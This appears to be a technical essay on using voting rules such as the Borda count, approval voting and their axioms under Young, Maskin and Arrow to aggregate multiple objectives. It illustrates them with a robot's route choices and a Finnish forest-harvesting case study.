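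Adding one option can change the gap between two others by at most one point per objective. This improves on range voting, where a single extreme option can outweigh everything else, but nothing limits how many options a search returns or how similar they are. Suppose the search returns route G, a worse version of A that takes 120 seconds, uses 150 kilojoules and passes close to obstacles for 110 metres. A beats G on all three objectives and gains 3 points. B beats G only on obstacles and gains 1, so A now wins.

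Removing dominated options before the count would eliminate E, F and G, but not every near-copy. Route H takes 101 seconds, uses 104 kilojoules and runs close to obstacles for 101 metres. It is practically the same route as A, but A does not dominate it because H uses one kilojoule less. Adding H to the Pareto front breaks the tie between A and B in A's favour.

| Routes on the list | A | B | C | D | Winner |
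| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to E | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | B |
| A to E, and F | 9 | 11 | 9 | 8 | B |
| A to E, and G | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | A |
| The front: A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | A and B tie |
| The front and H | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | A |

In a long list, an option's points on an objective, divided by the most it could get, are roughly its percentile. A second of delay costs a lot where many routes have similar times and almost nothing where few do. In this sense the weights come from the density of the list, which depends on the habits of the search algorithm as much as on the terrain. (Each objective still has the same overall spread. Without ties, every column contains the numbers from 0 to $n-1$ in some order, so the Borda count equalises both the range and the variance that the advocates of normalisation argue over.)

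An engineer can avoid this dependence by comparing every route against the same fixed list. For each objective (time, energy and obstacles), the robot could score a new route by the percentage of past trips in a stored log that it beats. These percentiles would not change when E or H joined the current options, so the order of A and B would not change either. Like the fixed anchors in range voting, the log adds information from outside the current options, and someone has to choose which log to use.

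### Two objectives

With exactly two objectives the Borda count has a peculiar weakness. Suppose the operator stops caring about time and judges the routes by energy and obstacles alone. D now dominates A, since it uses 100 kilojoules against 105 and passes 90 metres of obstacles against 100. B still dominates E. The Pareto front is D, C and B:

| Route | Energy (kilojoules) | Close to obstacles (metres) | Points on energy | Points on obstacles |
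| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 100 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 145 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 190 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three routes tie with 2 points, and all options tie in this way on every two-objective front where no two options are equal on either objective. If one option on the front is better than another on the first objective, it must be worse on the second, or it would dominate the other. The second ranking is therefore the reverse of the first. With $n$ options, an option ranked $r$ on the first objective is ranked $n+1-r$ on the second, so every option has the rank sum $n+1$ and therefore the same Borda count.

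If the dominated options stay on the list, they alone determine the winner. An option on the front beats each dominated option on at least one of the two objectives, since otherwise the dominated option would be better on both. So it gets one point for every dominated option, plus a second point for each one it dominates. The option on the front that dominates the most others wins. With A and E on the list, B and D tie at 5 points and C has 4. Removing only A makes B the winner, and removing only E makes D the winner.

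An engineer might hope to break the deadlock by weighting the two rankings unequally. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, an option's weighted rank sum is

$$w_1 r + w_2(n+1-r) = w_2(n+1) + (w_1 - w_2)\,r$$

This rises with $r$ if $w_1$ is larger and falls if $w_2$ is larger. The lowest total is therefore always at one end of the front, at the option that is best on the more heavily weighted objective, so unequal weights never select C. For example, weights of 51% on energy and 49% on obstacles select D, as do weights of 99% and 1%.

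A weighted sum of the measured values can select C, although it can never select an unsupported option. With a weight of 1 per kilojoule and 1 per metre, C totals 185, while D and B both total 190. C wins because it is slightly better than a route halfway between D and B would be. Ranking removes that advantage because it turns every two-objective front into evenly spaced points on a straight line, so a weighted sum of ranks can't single out any option between the two ends.

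With three or more objectives, the rankings no longer have to cancel, and the Borda count can usually separate the options. But two-objective problems are common and are a poor test of the rule. Corne and Knowles note that Bentley and Wakefield's experiment with rank sums in evolutionary search used only two-objective problems.

### Young's four conditions

In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that the Borda count is the only way of choosing winners from rankings that satisfies four conditions. Bouyssou and colleagues set them out for voters, and they carry over to objectives:

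- Neutrality: the choice depends only on the options' positions in the rankings, not on their names or the order in which they are listed.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one objective, the rule chooses the best option on that objective.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of objectives, each taken alone, have some winners in common, then exactly those common winners win when the groups are combined.
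- Cancellation: if every pair of options splits the objectives evenly, all the options tie.

Routes D, C and B show how the conditions work together. Energy and obstacles rank them in opposite orders, so every pair splits one to one, and cancellation requires a three-way tie. The deadlock on two-objective fronts therefore follows from cancellation, and any other rule that satisfies cancellation must tie there too. B is the fastest of the three routes, so by faithfulness it wins on time alone. B is the only winner common to time and the energy-obstacles pair, so by consistency it must win on all three objectives together.

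Bouyssou and colleagues regard cancellation as the most questionable of the four conditions. Declaring a tie when voters split evenly on every pair of options is prudent, but so is declaring one when the majority comparisons run in a circle, and choosing the first condition over the second is rather arbitrary. Cancellation is also a problem when applied to objectives because it lets any one of them offset any other, which assumes that they are all equally important.

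The Borda count can also be derived in other ways. Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, survey more than forty characterisations of scoring methods, including versions of Young's theorem for rankings with ties and for pairwise comparisons that may form cycles. They also list a result by Farkas and Nitzan, who derive the Borda count from closeness to unanimity. This closeness is the number of one-place moves up the rankings that a route needs to be first on every objective. B needs four moves and A needs five, so B is closer to unanimity.

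### Condorcet winners and losers

The Borda count does not always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. In the example where c and d withdraw, b beats each of the other three candidates by two votes to one, but a wins the full count. If the three voters are treated as objectives, b is the best of the four options on two objectives and the worst on the third, while a is never lower than second. If the third objective is the risk of injury, most engineers would probably prefer a.

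Condorcet's own example is harder to dismiss. It has 81 voters and three candidates, here x, y and z:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | x, y, z |
| 1 | x, z, y |
| 29 | y, x, z |
| 10 | y, z, x |
| 10 | z, x, y |
| 1 | z, y, x |

Head to head, candidate x beats y by 41 votes to 40 and z by 60 to 21, but y wins the Borda count with 109 points to x's 101. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changing the points for each place would make x win only if a second place were worth more than a first, because x has 31 first places and 39 seconds, while y has 39 firsts and 31 seconds. In 1974 Peter Fishburn proved the stronger result that, for any number of candidates from three up, there are elections in which every rule that gives more points for higher places ranks all but one of the other candidates above the Condorcet winner.

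The mathematician Donald Saari defends the Borda winner in Condorcet's example. He sets aside ten voters with each of the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, because these thirty form a circle that favours nobody. He also sets aside three voters who form a circle in the opposite direction. Of the 48 who remain, 28 prefer y to x and 20 prefer x to y, so y should win. The argument assumes that circles cancel out. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have proved that a rule which always elects the Condorcet winner cannot also leave its choice unchanged whenever such a circle of voters joins the election. Theorists still disagree about which of these two principles to give up.

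The Borda count never ranks a Condorcet loser first. A Condorcet loser is an option that, compared with any other option, loses on more objectives than it wins. The proof uses the link with margins. A Condorcet loser has a negative margin against every other option, so its margins add up to a negative total. The totals of all options sum to zero, because each margin is counted once as positive and once as negative. Some other option must therefore have a positive total and rank higher. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner always scores above the average, though not always highest.

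Nanson's method uses this fact to find the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It eliminates every option with a below-average Borda score, recounts, and repeats until one is left. For the robot, the average is 6 points, so E is eliminated first. The recount gives A and B 5 points and C and D 4, so C and D are eliminated next, and A then beats B by two objectives to one. The five routes have no Condorcet winner, since A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A. However, an option can lose under Nanson's method because it moved up in a ranking, which never happens under the Borda count.

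### Maskin's case for the Borda count

Arrow's impossibility theorem relies on an independence condition that the Borda count violates. The economist Eric Maskin argues that this condition is too strict. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he proposes a weaker one, which lets the collective order of x and y depend only on how each voter orders them and how many other options the voter places between them. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests calling this "middle" independence, because a third option affects the order of x and y only when it moves into or out of the middle between them.

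The reason for admitting this information is that it is evidence of how strongly a voter prefers x to y. Suppose a voter's values for three options are 10, 6 and 1, and an observer does not know which value belongs to which option. If the voter ranks x first, z second and y third, the gap between x and y is 9. If the voter ranks x directly above y, the gap is 4 when z is last and 5 when z is first. Maskin proves that, whatever the values, the expected gap is larger when z lies between x and y, as long as the observer has no advance reason to treat the options differently.

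In his example, 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. With 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, x beats y by 245 points to 210 per hundred voters, although a majority prefers y. If the first group moves z to the bottom, y wins by 255 to 245. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal because nobody has changed their order of x and y. Maskin's condition permits it because the first group's preference for x over y now looks weaker.

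Maskin then shows that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies the new condition together with five others. The rule must work for every set of rankings, treat voters alike, treat options alike, and respond positively when an option rises in voters' rankings. The fifth is a mild condition related to Young's consistency. If several separate groups of voters all produce the same strict collective ranking, its top option must also win when the groups vote together. Maskin argues that practically every voting rule in use satisfies these five, so the weakened independence condition is what distinguishes the Borda count from the others.

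The proof assumes a continuum of voters, which is far from a case with three objectives. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many voters by also requiring that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences. With three objectives, though, changing one ranking changes a third of the electorate. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finite electorates and more than three options, which is the usual situation in engineering.

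Three options are a special case. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules for three options that satisfy Maskin's weakened independence and the usual conditions, but not the one about groups. Maskin quotes an example of Gendler's. Let $b_k$ be the fraction of voters who rank x exactly $k$ places above y, with negative $k$ when y is higher. The Borda count places x above y when

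$$(2b_2 - b_{-1}) + (b_1 - 2b_{-2}) > 0$$

Gendler's rule multiplies the first bracket by $6 + b_2 + b_{-1}$ and the second by $6 + b_1 + b_{-2}$ before adding. Both factors lie between 6 and 7, so this rule differs only slightly from the Borda count, but Gendler shows that others can differ greatly. For three options, then, the condition about groups rules out more than its mildness suggests.

Maskin's argument is much stronger for objectives that come only as rankings, such as an expert's ordering of designs by appearance, than for objectives that can be measured. Maskin works from rankings because no experiment can verify how strongly a person prefers one option to another, and because people who state their own intensities have an incentive to exaggerate. But a stopwatch can verify that A is 38 seconds faster than B. When such measurements exist, estimating the gap between two routes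 from the number of routes ranked between them discards information and can give the wrong answer. For example, C and D are adjacent in the time ranking but 50 seconds apart, while A and C have B between them and are only 40 seconds apart. The argument also assumes that the options are interchangeable in advance, which is false if someone deliberately adds near-copies of a favourite, as with G and H.

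Maskin's weakened condition does not protect the robot from route E either. E ranks second on obstacles, between B and A, and the condition allows an option ranked between two others to affect their order. An option that is never ranked between them cannot reverse them. The condition does rule out the spoilers familiar from ordinary elections, where a candidate takes first-place votes from a similar rival.

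Other critics accept that intensity matters but object to what the Borda count sacrifices for it. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan compare the Borda count with majority rule by the expected erosion of the principle each violates. The Borda count violates respect for majorities, while majority rule violates respect for intensity. By this measure, they find majority rule superior.

Of Maskin's conditions, an engineer is most likely to drop equal treatment of voters. Maskin notes that a Borda count with different weights for different voters satisfies all the others. Someone has to choose the weights, because the conditions don't determine them. If the robot's operator counts obstacles twice, B wins with 12 points to C's 8, while A stays at 7 because it has no points on obstacles.

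## Approval voting: counting the objectives an option satisfies

Approval voting records only whether each option passes or fails each objective, and the option with the most passes wins. In an election, voters decide for themselves how good a candidate has to be to get their vote. When objectives take the place of voters, somebody has to choose a pass threshold for each objective, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

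Suppose the robot's operator approves a route on each objective where it is better than average. The averages for the five routes are 153.6 seconds, 148 kilojoules and 48 metres.

| Route | Time | Energy | Obstacles | Approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | pass | pass | fail | 2 |
| B | pass | fail | pass | 2 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| D | fail | pass | fail | 1 |
| E | fail | fail | pass | 1 |

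C wins, although it is not the best route on any objective. With the same table, A wins under range voting and B wins under the Borda count.

Approval voting has an exchange rate between objectives too, but it is a strange one because crossing a threshold is worth a full vote and every other improvement is worth nothing. C passes on energy by 3 kilojoules and A by 43, but each gets one vote for it. If C used 149 kilojoules instead of 145, the average would rise to 148.8, so C would fail on energy and tie with A and B at 2 votes.

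### How the threshold picks the winner

The median is an obvious alternative to the average, but C is the median route on all three objectives, so its result depends on whether the program compares routes with the median using "≤" or "<". With "≤", a route at the median passes, so C gets 3 approvals and wins. With "<", a route has to be better than the median, so C gets none and finishes last.

Adding or removing an option also changes the average. Without E, the average energy falls to 135 kilojoules, so C no longer meets the energy objective and A, B and C tie. Adding H, the near-copy of A, has much the same effect.

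| Threshold | A | B | C | D | E | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better than average | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | C |
| At the median or better | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | C |
| Strictly better than the median | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A and B tie |
| Best on the objective | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, B and D tie |
| Anything but the worst | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | B, C and D tie |
| Better than average, without E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | A, B and C tie |
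| Better than average, with H added | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | A, B, C and H tie |

The robot's table is not unusual in having a winner that depends on the approval cutoff. In Shvydun's example with eight criteria and four options, a and d tie if only first places count as approvals, b wins if the top two places count, and c wins if the top three do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Steven Brams's proof that, in elections, sincere voters can always elect a Condorcet winner by approval, but they may also elect somebody else, even a Condorcet loser. Voting theorists have argued over whether this flexibility is a virtue.

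An operator who can set the thresholds after seeing the list can make any undominated option win, provided it has no exact duplicate. To elect B, the operator sets the limits at B's own values of 138 seconds, 190 kilojoules and 0 metres. B then passes all three, and another route could do so only if it were at least as good as B on every objective. This method also works for unsupported options, so approval voting can reach the parts of the front that weighted sums miss, but the winner then depends entirely on the thresholds.

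There is an argument for the average as a threshold, but it was made for voters. Kellogg School of Management's *Approval Voting* considers a voter who has no idea which candidates will be in a close race. A vote for $x$ could help $x$ beat any of the others, so its expected benefit is proportional to

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \big(u(x) - u(y)\big)$$

where $u$ is the voter's utility. The sum is positive exactly when $x$ is better than the average candidate, so the voter should approve everyone above average. But energy use has no stake in a close race, and nothing in this reasoning makes 148 kilojoules a meaningful limit for a robot.

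The same article shows roughly how much is lost by reducing utilities to passes and fails. With three candidates, a large electorate and utilities drawn independently from a uniform distribution, approval voting with this threshold achieves 87.5% of the greatest possible gain over a random choice. The Borda count achieves 86.6%, and voting for a single favourite 75%. Approval voting does surprisingly well here for such a crude ballot, but I expect it to do much worse with three objectives, because the errors from individual thresholds average out over a large electorate but not over three objectives.

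### Dominated options at the top

Adding F, the 600-second route, raises the averages to 228 seconds and 223 kilojoules. Every other route now passes on time and energy. B, C and E also pass on obstacles, so they tie for first place with 3 approvals each, even though B dominates E.

A dominated option can never win alone. B is at least as good as E on every objective, so B meets every threshold that E meets and its count can't be lower. But the two can tie, because B and E may fall on the same side of every threshold even where B is better. Range voting and the Borda count avoid such ties because any advantage raises an option's total.

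To avoid choosing a dominated option, the operator can remove all dominated options before the count, or count first and then remove any dominated options from the tied winners. Both methods give the same result when the thresholds are fixed, but they may differ when the thresholds are averages, because removing options changes the averages. For example, among the original five routes, C wins outright if E stays in the count, but removing E first leaves a three-way tie.

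Neither repair does much to prevent ties in general. Three objectives allow only four possible counts, from 0 to 3, so even when no route is dominated, several will often tie for the highest count and choosing among them will require another method.

### Fixed requirements and satisficing

Suppose instead that the operator has a delivery deadline of 150 seconds, an energy budget of 150 kilojoules and a limit of 45 metres near obstacles. Each route passes on the same objectives as it did with the averages, so C again wins with 3. But each route's count now depends only on its own figures. Removing E or adding F or H can't change the order of the other routes, so approval voting with fixed requirements satisfies independence of irrelevant options.

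This holds only if the values don't depend on the list. A threshold of 0.5 on normalised scores is the midpoint between the best and worst options present, so it can move when the list changes. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) uses fixed thresholds common to all voters, but applies them to utilities that add up to 1 for each voter. If voters rescale their utilities when a candidate joins, the other candidates can drop below a threshold without getting any worse.

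Fixed limits can still be badly chosen. If the operator tightens the obstacle limit to 35 metres, A, B and C tie at 2. If the operator allows 200 seconds and 200 kilojoules, B, C and E all meet every limit. But a deadline or an energy budget, like the fixed anchors in range voting, is at least based on something outside the list of options.

Approval voting with fixed requirements is related to satisficing, the policy of accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in the 1950s. He called the dividing line an aspiration level, and a Competition Policy International introduction to his 1955 paper quotes his definition of it as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory". A satisficing robot that examined the five routes in alphabetical order would reject A and B, accept C, and never look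 at D or E. Approval voting has to examine every option, but it also returns an answer when no option meets every requirement.

One of Simon's examples is a house seller who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. Offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars are then both acceptable, though any sensible seller prefers 25,000. Satisficing is still defensible when offers arrive one at a time, since the seller can't know whether a better one is coming. An operator who already has B and E on the same list doesn't face that uncertainty, which is why approval voting needs the check for dominance.

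Counting is also the wrong way to handle a mandatory requirement. Without C, A and B would tie at 2, even though A spends 100 metres near obstacles and the limit is 45. If that is a real safety limit, it should rule out A before the vote, and the other objectives can then decide among the remaining routes.

### Multicriteria approval

Niall Fraser and Jaret Hauge adapted approval voting to decisions with several objectives. *Environmental decision making using dichotomous preferences* (Hauge and Fraser, 1994) presented an early version for engineering design, where some factors are hard to quantify. *Multicriteria approval* (1998) presented the full method and demonstrated it on an industrial purchase. In the full method, all options that are better than average count as approved, and the decision maker must also rank the objectives by importance.

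The method compares options in pairs, working down from the most important objective. For options $x$ and $y$, let $g_j$ be 1 if $x$ passes objective $j$ and $y$ fails it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they both pass or both fail. Option $x$ is "ordinally dominant" if, against every other option, the running total never falls below zero:

$$g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_k \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } k$$

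An early lead can therefore pay for a later loss, but a later lead can't make up for an early loss.

This condition has a neat interpretation in terms of weights. Suppose each pass counts for a weight $w_j$, and the weights never increase going down the order of importance. With $w_{m+1} = 0$, the weighted difference between $x$ and $y$ is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j g_j = \sum_{k=1}^{m} (w_k - w_{k+1})(g_1 + \dots + g_k)$$

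If $x$ is ordinally dominant, neither factor on the right is ever negative, so no other option has a higher weighted count under any weights that respect the order. The decision maker doesn't have to give numerical weights, but the method still depends on the order of the weights.

Without E, for example, A, B and C tie at 2 approvals. If energy is the most important objective, A becomes ordinally dominant. If obstacles are the most important, B and C beat A but pass exactly the same objectives, which Fraser and Hauge call deadlocked. Other cases are indeterminate. If one option passes only the most important of three objectives and another passes only the other two, weights of 60, 25 and 15 favour the first option, while weights of 40, 30 and 30 favour the second. Both sets of weights fit the ranking, so the decision maker has to give more information.

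### Thirty ways to harvest a stand of pine

Three owners of a forest in Kuusamo, north-eastern Finland, used the method to decide how to harvest 3.8 hectares of it. In *Evaluation of the Multicriteria Approval Method for Timber-Harvesting Group Decision Support*, Laukkanen, Palander and colleagues (2005) combined five treatments (from clear-felling to several kinds of thinning), three sets of machinery and two seasons into 30 alternatives. The owners settled on five objectives: net income, recreation, nature conservation, little damage to the remaining trees, and work for local contractors. The last was measured by how far away the contractor lived.

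The researchers estimated income with forest-planning software. Two experts ranked the alternatives for conservation, and the owners negotiated a ranking for recreation. The damage estimates were rougher because nobody had studied Finnish stands with this mixture of tall and short trees. The researchers used the median as the threshold for every objective and tested two versions of the method.

In the first version, each owner ranked the objectives separately. An option earned 5 points for a pass on an owner's most important objective, 4 for a pass on the next, and so on down to 1, and the researchers added up its points from all three owners. The second version was Fraser and Hauge's method with a single joint ranking. The researchers built this ranking in two ways, by a Borda count of the owners' rankings and by letting each owner divide 100 votes among the objectives. Both gave the same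 order: income, recreation, local contractors, logging damage, conservation.

Alternative 8, a winter harvest by chainsaw that leaves seed trees standing, won under both versions. It was the only alternative to satisfy all five objectives, and it scored the maximum of 45 points. Alternative 28, a winter thinning from above with a harvester, came second with 38.

| Objective | Median | Alternative 8 | Alternative 10 | Alternative 28 |
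| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net income (euros) | 6,511 | 7,547 | 9,310 | 7,016 |
| Recreation (rank) | 15–16 | 11 | 21 | 9 |
| Contractor's distance (km) | 26 | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Damaged stems | 60–62 | 9 | 9 | 84 |
| Conservation (rank) | 15–16 | 10 | 12 | 3 |

The agreement between the versions is weak evidence for either. If only one option satisfies every objective, it wins under any order of importance, so the owners' rankings could not affect first place, though they did affect lower places. One owner ranked logging damage second, and that owner's scores put eight alternatives ahead of number 28.

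Laukkanen and colleagues also concluded that the results were not sensitive to the thresholds, because alternative 8 won again when they replaced the median with the mean for the numerical objectives. In the first version of this test, alternative 28 fell to 28 points, behind three alternatives with 30. This seems to be an error, because the published table marks contractors who live 26 kilometres away as failing the distance objective, although the mean distance is 26.7. Correcting this gives alternative 28 its original 38 points and second place.

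Second place also depended on counting values exactly at the median as passes. If they had counted as failures, alternative 28 would have lost its approval for local contractors, and alternative 14, which has the lowest income of all thirty at 1,093 euros, would have come second with 32 points.

The mean and median incomes are close together, so swapping them was a weak test. If the owners had wanted at least 9,000 euros, alternative 8 would have dropped to 32 points in the first version and alternative 10 would have won with 34. Alternative 8 earns about 3,000 euros less than the most profitable alternative, and the count doesn't show whether its other merits are worth that much.

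The researchers doubted that means and medians suit practical decisions, and suggested letting owners set their own limits, which would not depend on the list. They recommended the method mainly for cases where information is poor or better information is expensive, and warned that the study was too small to support general conclusions. The owners kept options 8 and 28 for negotiations with timber buyers and logging contractors, whose bids would decide between them.

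### Combined approval voting

A failed threshold can mean that an option is bad, or only that it is not especially good. Combined approval voting separates these cases by having each objective give an option +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval or 0 for neither. The option with the highest total wins. Korpan's path planner VBMO uses this variant. The rationale for it in *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* (2011) is that a decision about whether an option is good should weigh the support for "good" against the support for "not good", and that a missing approval is not the same as a vote against.

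For measured objectives, this requires two thresholds instead of one. Suppose the operator approves of times up to 120 seconds and disapproves of times over 180, approves of energy use up to 120 kilojoules and disapproves of more than 180, and approves of up to 20 metres near obstacles and disapproves of more than 80. A wins with 1 point, from two approvals and one disapproval. B and C get 0, and D and E get −1. C won when it only had to be better than average, but it is now neutral on all the objectives.

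If no objective is ever neutral, an option with $a$ approvals out of $m$ has $m - a$ disapprovals and a total of $2a - m$, which gives the same order as counting approvals. Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, found that strategic voters would never abstain on a candidate, so both rules would elect the same one. Objectives don't vote strategically, so some can be neutral, and the two rules can then rank options differently.

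### When every objective is pass or fail

Some objectives are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a route crosses a road or whether a design meets a regulation. If all the objectives are like this, approval voting loses no detail by counting only whether an option satisfies each one, so it avoids most of its usual problems.

Objectives that two options both pass or both fail don't affect the comparison between them. The margin of $x$ over $y$ is the number of objectives only $x$ passes minus the number only $y$ passes, which equals the difference between their approval counts. Majority comparisons therefore can't form a cycle, and the option with the most approvals never loses a majority comparison. In *Approval Voting* (1978), Brams and Fishburn proved that when voters sort candidates into just two groups, approval voting is the only rule that guarantees such a winner without asking voters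 for rankings.

When every objective is pass or fail, the three rules also rank the options in the same order. Normalisation turns a pass into 1 and a fail into 0, so range voting counts passes, as approval voting does. The Borda count with half points for ties gives a pass $n/2$ more points than a fail on every objective that some options pass and others fail, so it produces the same order.

Even Arrow's conditions become compatible. Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, proved that with at least three options, approval voting is the only way to turn pass-or-fail judgements into a collective ranking that meets four conditions:

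- The order of two options depends only on how each objective sorts those two.
- All objectives count equally.
- Two options tie if no objective separates them.
- An option ranks above another if it does better on every objective.

These conditions also imply that an option ranks above another if it does better on one objective and no worse on the rest, where "better" means passing an objective the other fails. B's 62-second advantage over E doesn't count if both routes meet the deadline, so their tie is consistent with this result. If an operator reduces a finer scale to pass or fail, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an option that does better on the finer scale will rank higher.

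Fishburn characterised approval voting in the late 1970s for a set of voters that can vary. *Approval voting under dichotomous preferences* (2022) builds on a version with three conditions. Faithfulness and consistency carry over from Young's theorem, except that faithfulness now means that if there is only one objective, every option that satisfies it wins. The third condition, disjoint equality, requires that if there are two objectives and no option satisfies both, all the options that satisfy either one tie.

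The fixed limits of 150 seconds, 150 kilojoules and 45 metres illustrate the conditions. Options A, B and C meet the time limit, and A, C and D meet the energy limit, so by consistency A and C win on the two objectives together. B, C and E meet the obstacle limit, so C is the only winner on all three. If C were not on the list, A and D would meet the energy limit, and B and E would meet the obstacle limit. These two sets don't overlap, so by disjoint equality all four options would tie. Adding the time limit, which A and B meet, would then narrow the winners to those two.

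Disjoint equality is the condition an engineer is most likely to question, because it treats a pass on energy as exactly as good as a pass on obstacles. A reviewer of the 2022 paper questions the premise instead, that voters really see only two grades. In the reviewer's example, five voters grade two candidates:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
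| First | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | good | good |
| Second | poor | acceptable | good | good | very good |

The first candidate wins by 5 votes to 4 if approval means "at least acceptable", but the second wins by 3 to 2 if it means "at least good". Balinski and Laraki (2020) argue in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* that approval voting has serious drawbacks, and they prefer a rule that compares candidates by their median grades.

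In *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, Ceron and Gonzalez study what distinguishes approval voting from other rules when voters may submit any kind of ballot. One of the conditions they identify, which the Borda count violates, is that one additional voter can never unseat all the previous winners. Under approval voting, an option that trails by one vote can at best tie when a new objective is added. Under the Borda count, adding a fourth objective, staying off roads, changed the winner from B to A. An engineer who keeps adding minor objectives may welcome approval voting's stability, but it also prevents a serious new objective, such as avoiding the risk of hitting a child, from overturning the result by itself.

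## What the theorems of voting theory imply when objectives are the voters

The Borda count, and range voting with a scale taken from the list, can both reverse the order of two routes when a third joins. An engineer might hope that a cleverer rule would avoid this without giving anything up. Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1950, rules that out for any method that works from rankings alone. Once there are three or more options, no such method meets all five of the conditions below, which Arrow stated for citizens and which read as follows for objectives:

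- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer however the objectives rank the options.
- Ordering: the answer is a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but without cycles.
- Weak Pareto: an option that is better than another on every objective ranks above it.
- Non-dictatorship: no single objective always prevails whenever it separates two options.
- Independence: the overall order of two options depends only on how each objective orders those two.

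The Borda count fails only the independence condition, and majority comparisons fail only the ordering condition because they can form a cycle, as they do among routes A, B and D.

### Which conditions should hold for objectives

Weak Pareto is the easiest condition to accept. If one route is better than another on time, energy and obstacles but the operator still prefers the other, an objective is missing from the list.

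Non-dictatorship is less compelling for objectives than for people. An engineer who puts safety first, and considers time only when two routes are equally safe, has made safety a dictator in Arrow's sense. This method meets the other four conditions and treats no person unfairly. But measured values rarely tie, so the top objective decides almost everything. If obstacles come first, the robot ranks E second, although E is the slowest route and uses the most energy. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, quotes the engineers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson, who say that dictatorship by one criterion "is not a rational solution".

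Unrestricted domain has drawn more criticism from philosophers. Susan Hurley concluded that it is out of place for moral criteria, since a criterion, unlike a voter, can't change how it ranks the same options. That is persuasive for a single decision where all the figures are known, but less so for software. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow wanted rules that people could choose before they knew anyone's preferences. The robot's programmer likewise has to choose a rule before anyone has measured tomorrow's routes.

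Physics excludes some combinations of rankings. Broniatowski (2017), in *Do design decisions depend on "dictators"?*, gives the example of control systems, where a faster response is less accurate. These constraints help only if they exclude the combinations that produce cycles, and the robot's table contains one such combination.

Arrow later defended the ordering condition, which may look excessive for a robot that needs only a winner, by arguing that the choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it. Suppose the robot compares routes A, B and D two at a time by majority. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to D. If it starts with B and D, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and D, D wins and then loses to B. The programmer therefore determines the route by setting the order of comparisons.

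Requiring only strict preferences to be transitive helps little. Allan Gibbard showed that a group of voters then takes the dictator's place. The group decides the ranking when its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference opposed to their own. If every objective belongs to this group, one route ranks strictly above another only when it dominates it, so the robot still has to choose among the same four routes on the Pareto front.

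Bouyssou and colleagues separate independence into two prohibitions. A rule's comparison of A with B may not depend on other options, and it may not depend on the size of the differences between A and B. For measured objectives, the first prohibition is sensible, but the second is hard to defend because it discards the measurements.

Researchers dispute how much harm comes from breaking the first prohibition. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, showed that the pairwise comparison charts many designers use give the same results as the Borda count. They called the theoretical consequences of losing independence "devastating" but doubted that the practical ones are. Munda (2011), in *Choosing Aggregation Rules for Composite Indicators*, is more concerned and gives an example in which four options score 13, 12, 11 and 6. When the last-placed option is removed,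 the other three score 6, 7 and 8, which reverses their order.

### The dispute in engineering design

In 1996 the engineer George Hazelrigg argued that Arrow's theorem undermines popular design methods such as Total Quality Management and Quality Function Deployment, which try to build customers' wishes into a product. He called them "logically inconsistent" and warned of "highly erroneous results". In his example, which Broniatowski quotes, a decision-maker with cyclic preferences among an apple, a pear and an orange pays a penny to swap the apple for the pear, another to swap the pear for the orange, and a third to get the apple back. This can repeat indefinitely, losing the decision-maker three pennies each time.

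The same could happen to the robot if its objectives voted on two routes at a time, whether by majority, by the Borda count or by range voting with a relative scale. Starting from A, it would give something up to switch to D, then again to switch to B, and again to return to A. A single vote on all the routes avoids this because it ranks them in one order.

Hazelrigg also held that cycles are the norm in groups. Bouyssou and colleagues report that with 25 voters and 11 candidates there is no Condorcet winner about half the time, but this assumes that every ranking is equally likely. Broniatowski simulated groups whose members share some view of how the options relate to one another. Even a little shared structure made cycles much rarer, and with slightly more, the probability of a cycle never exceeded 5%.

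Hazelrigg was writing about groups of people. Scott and Antonsson (1999) replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem applies only indirectly to design, because designers explicitly compare degrees of preference, a comparison that social choice lacks. They added that engineering requirements nearly always take one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. From this they concluded that preferences in design are single-peaked.

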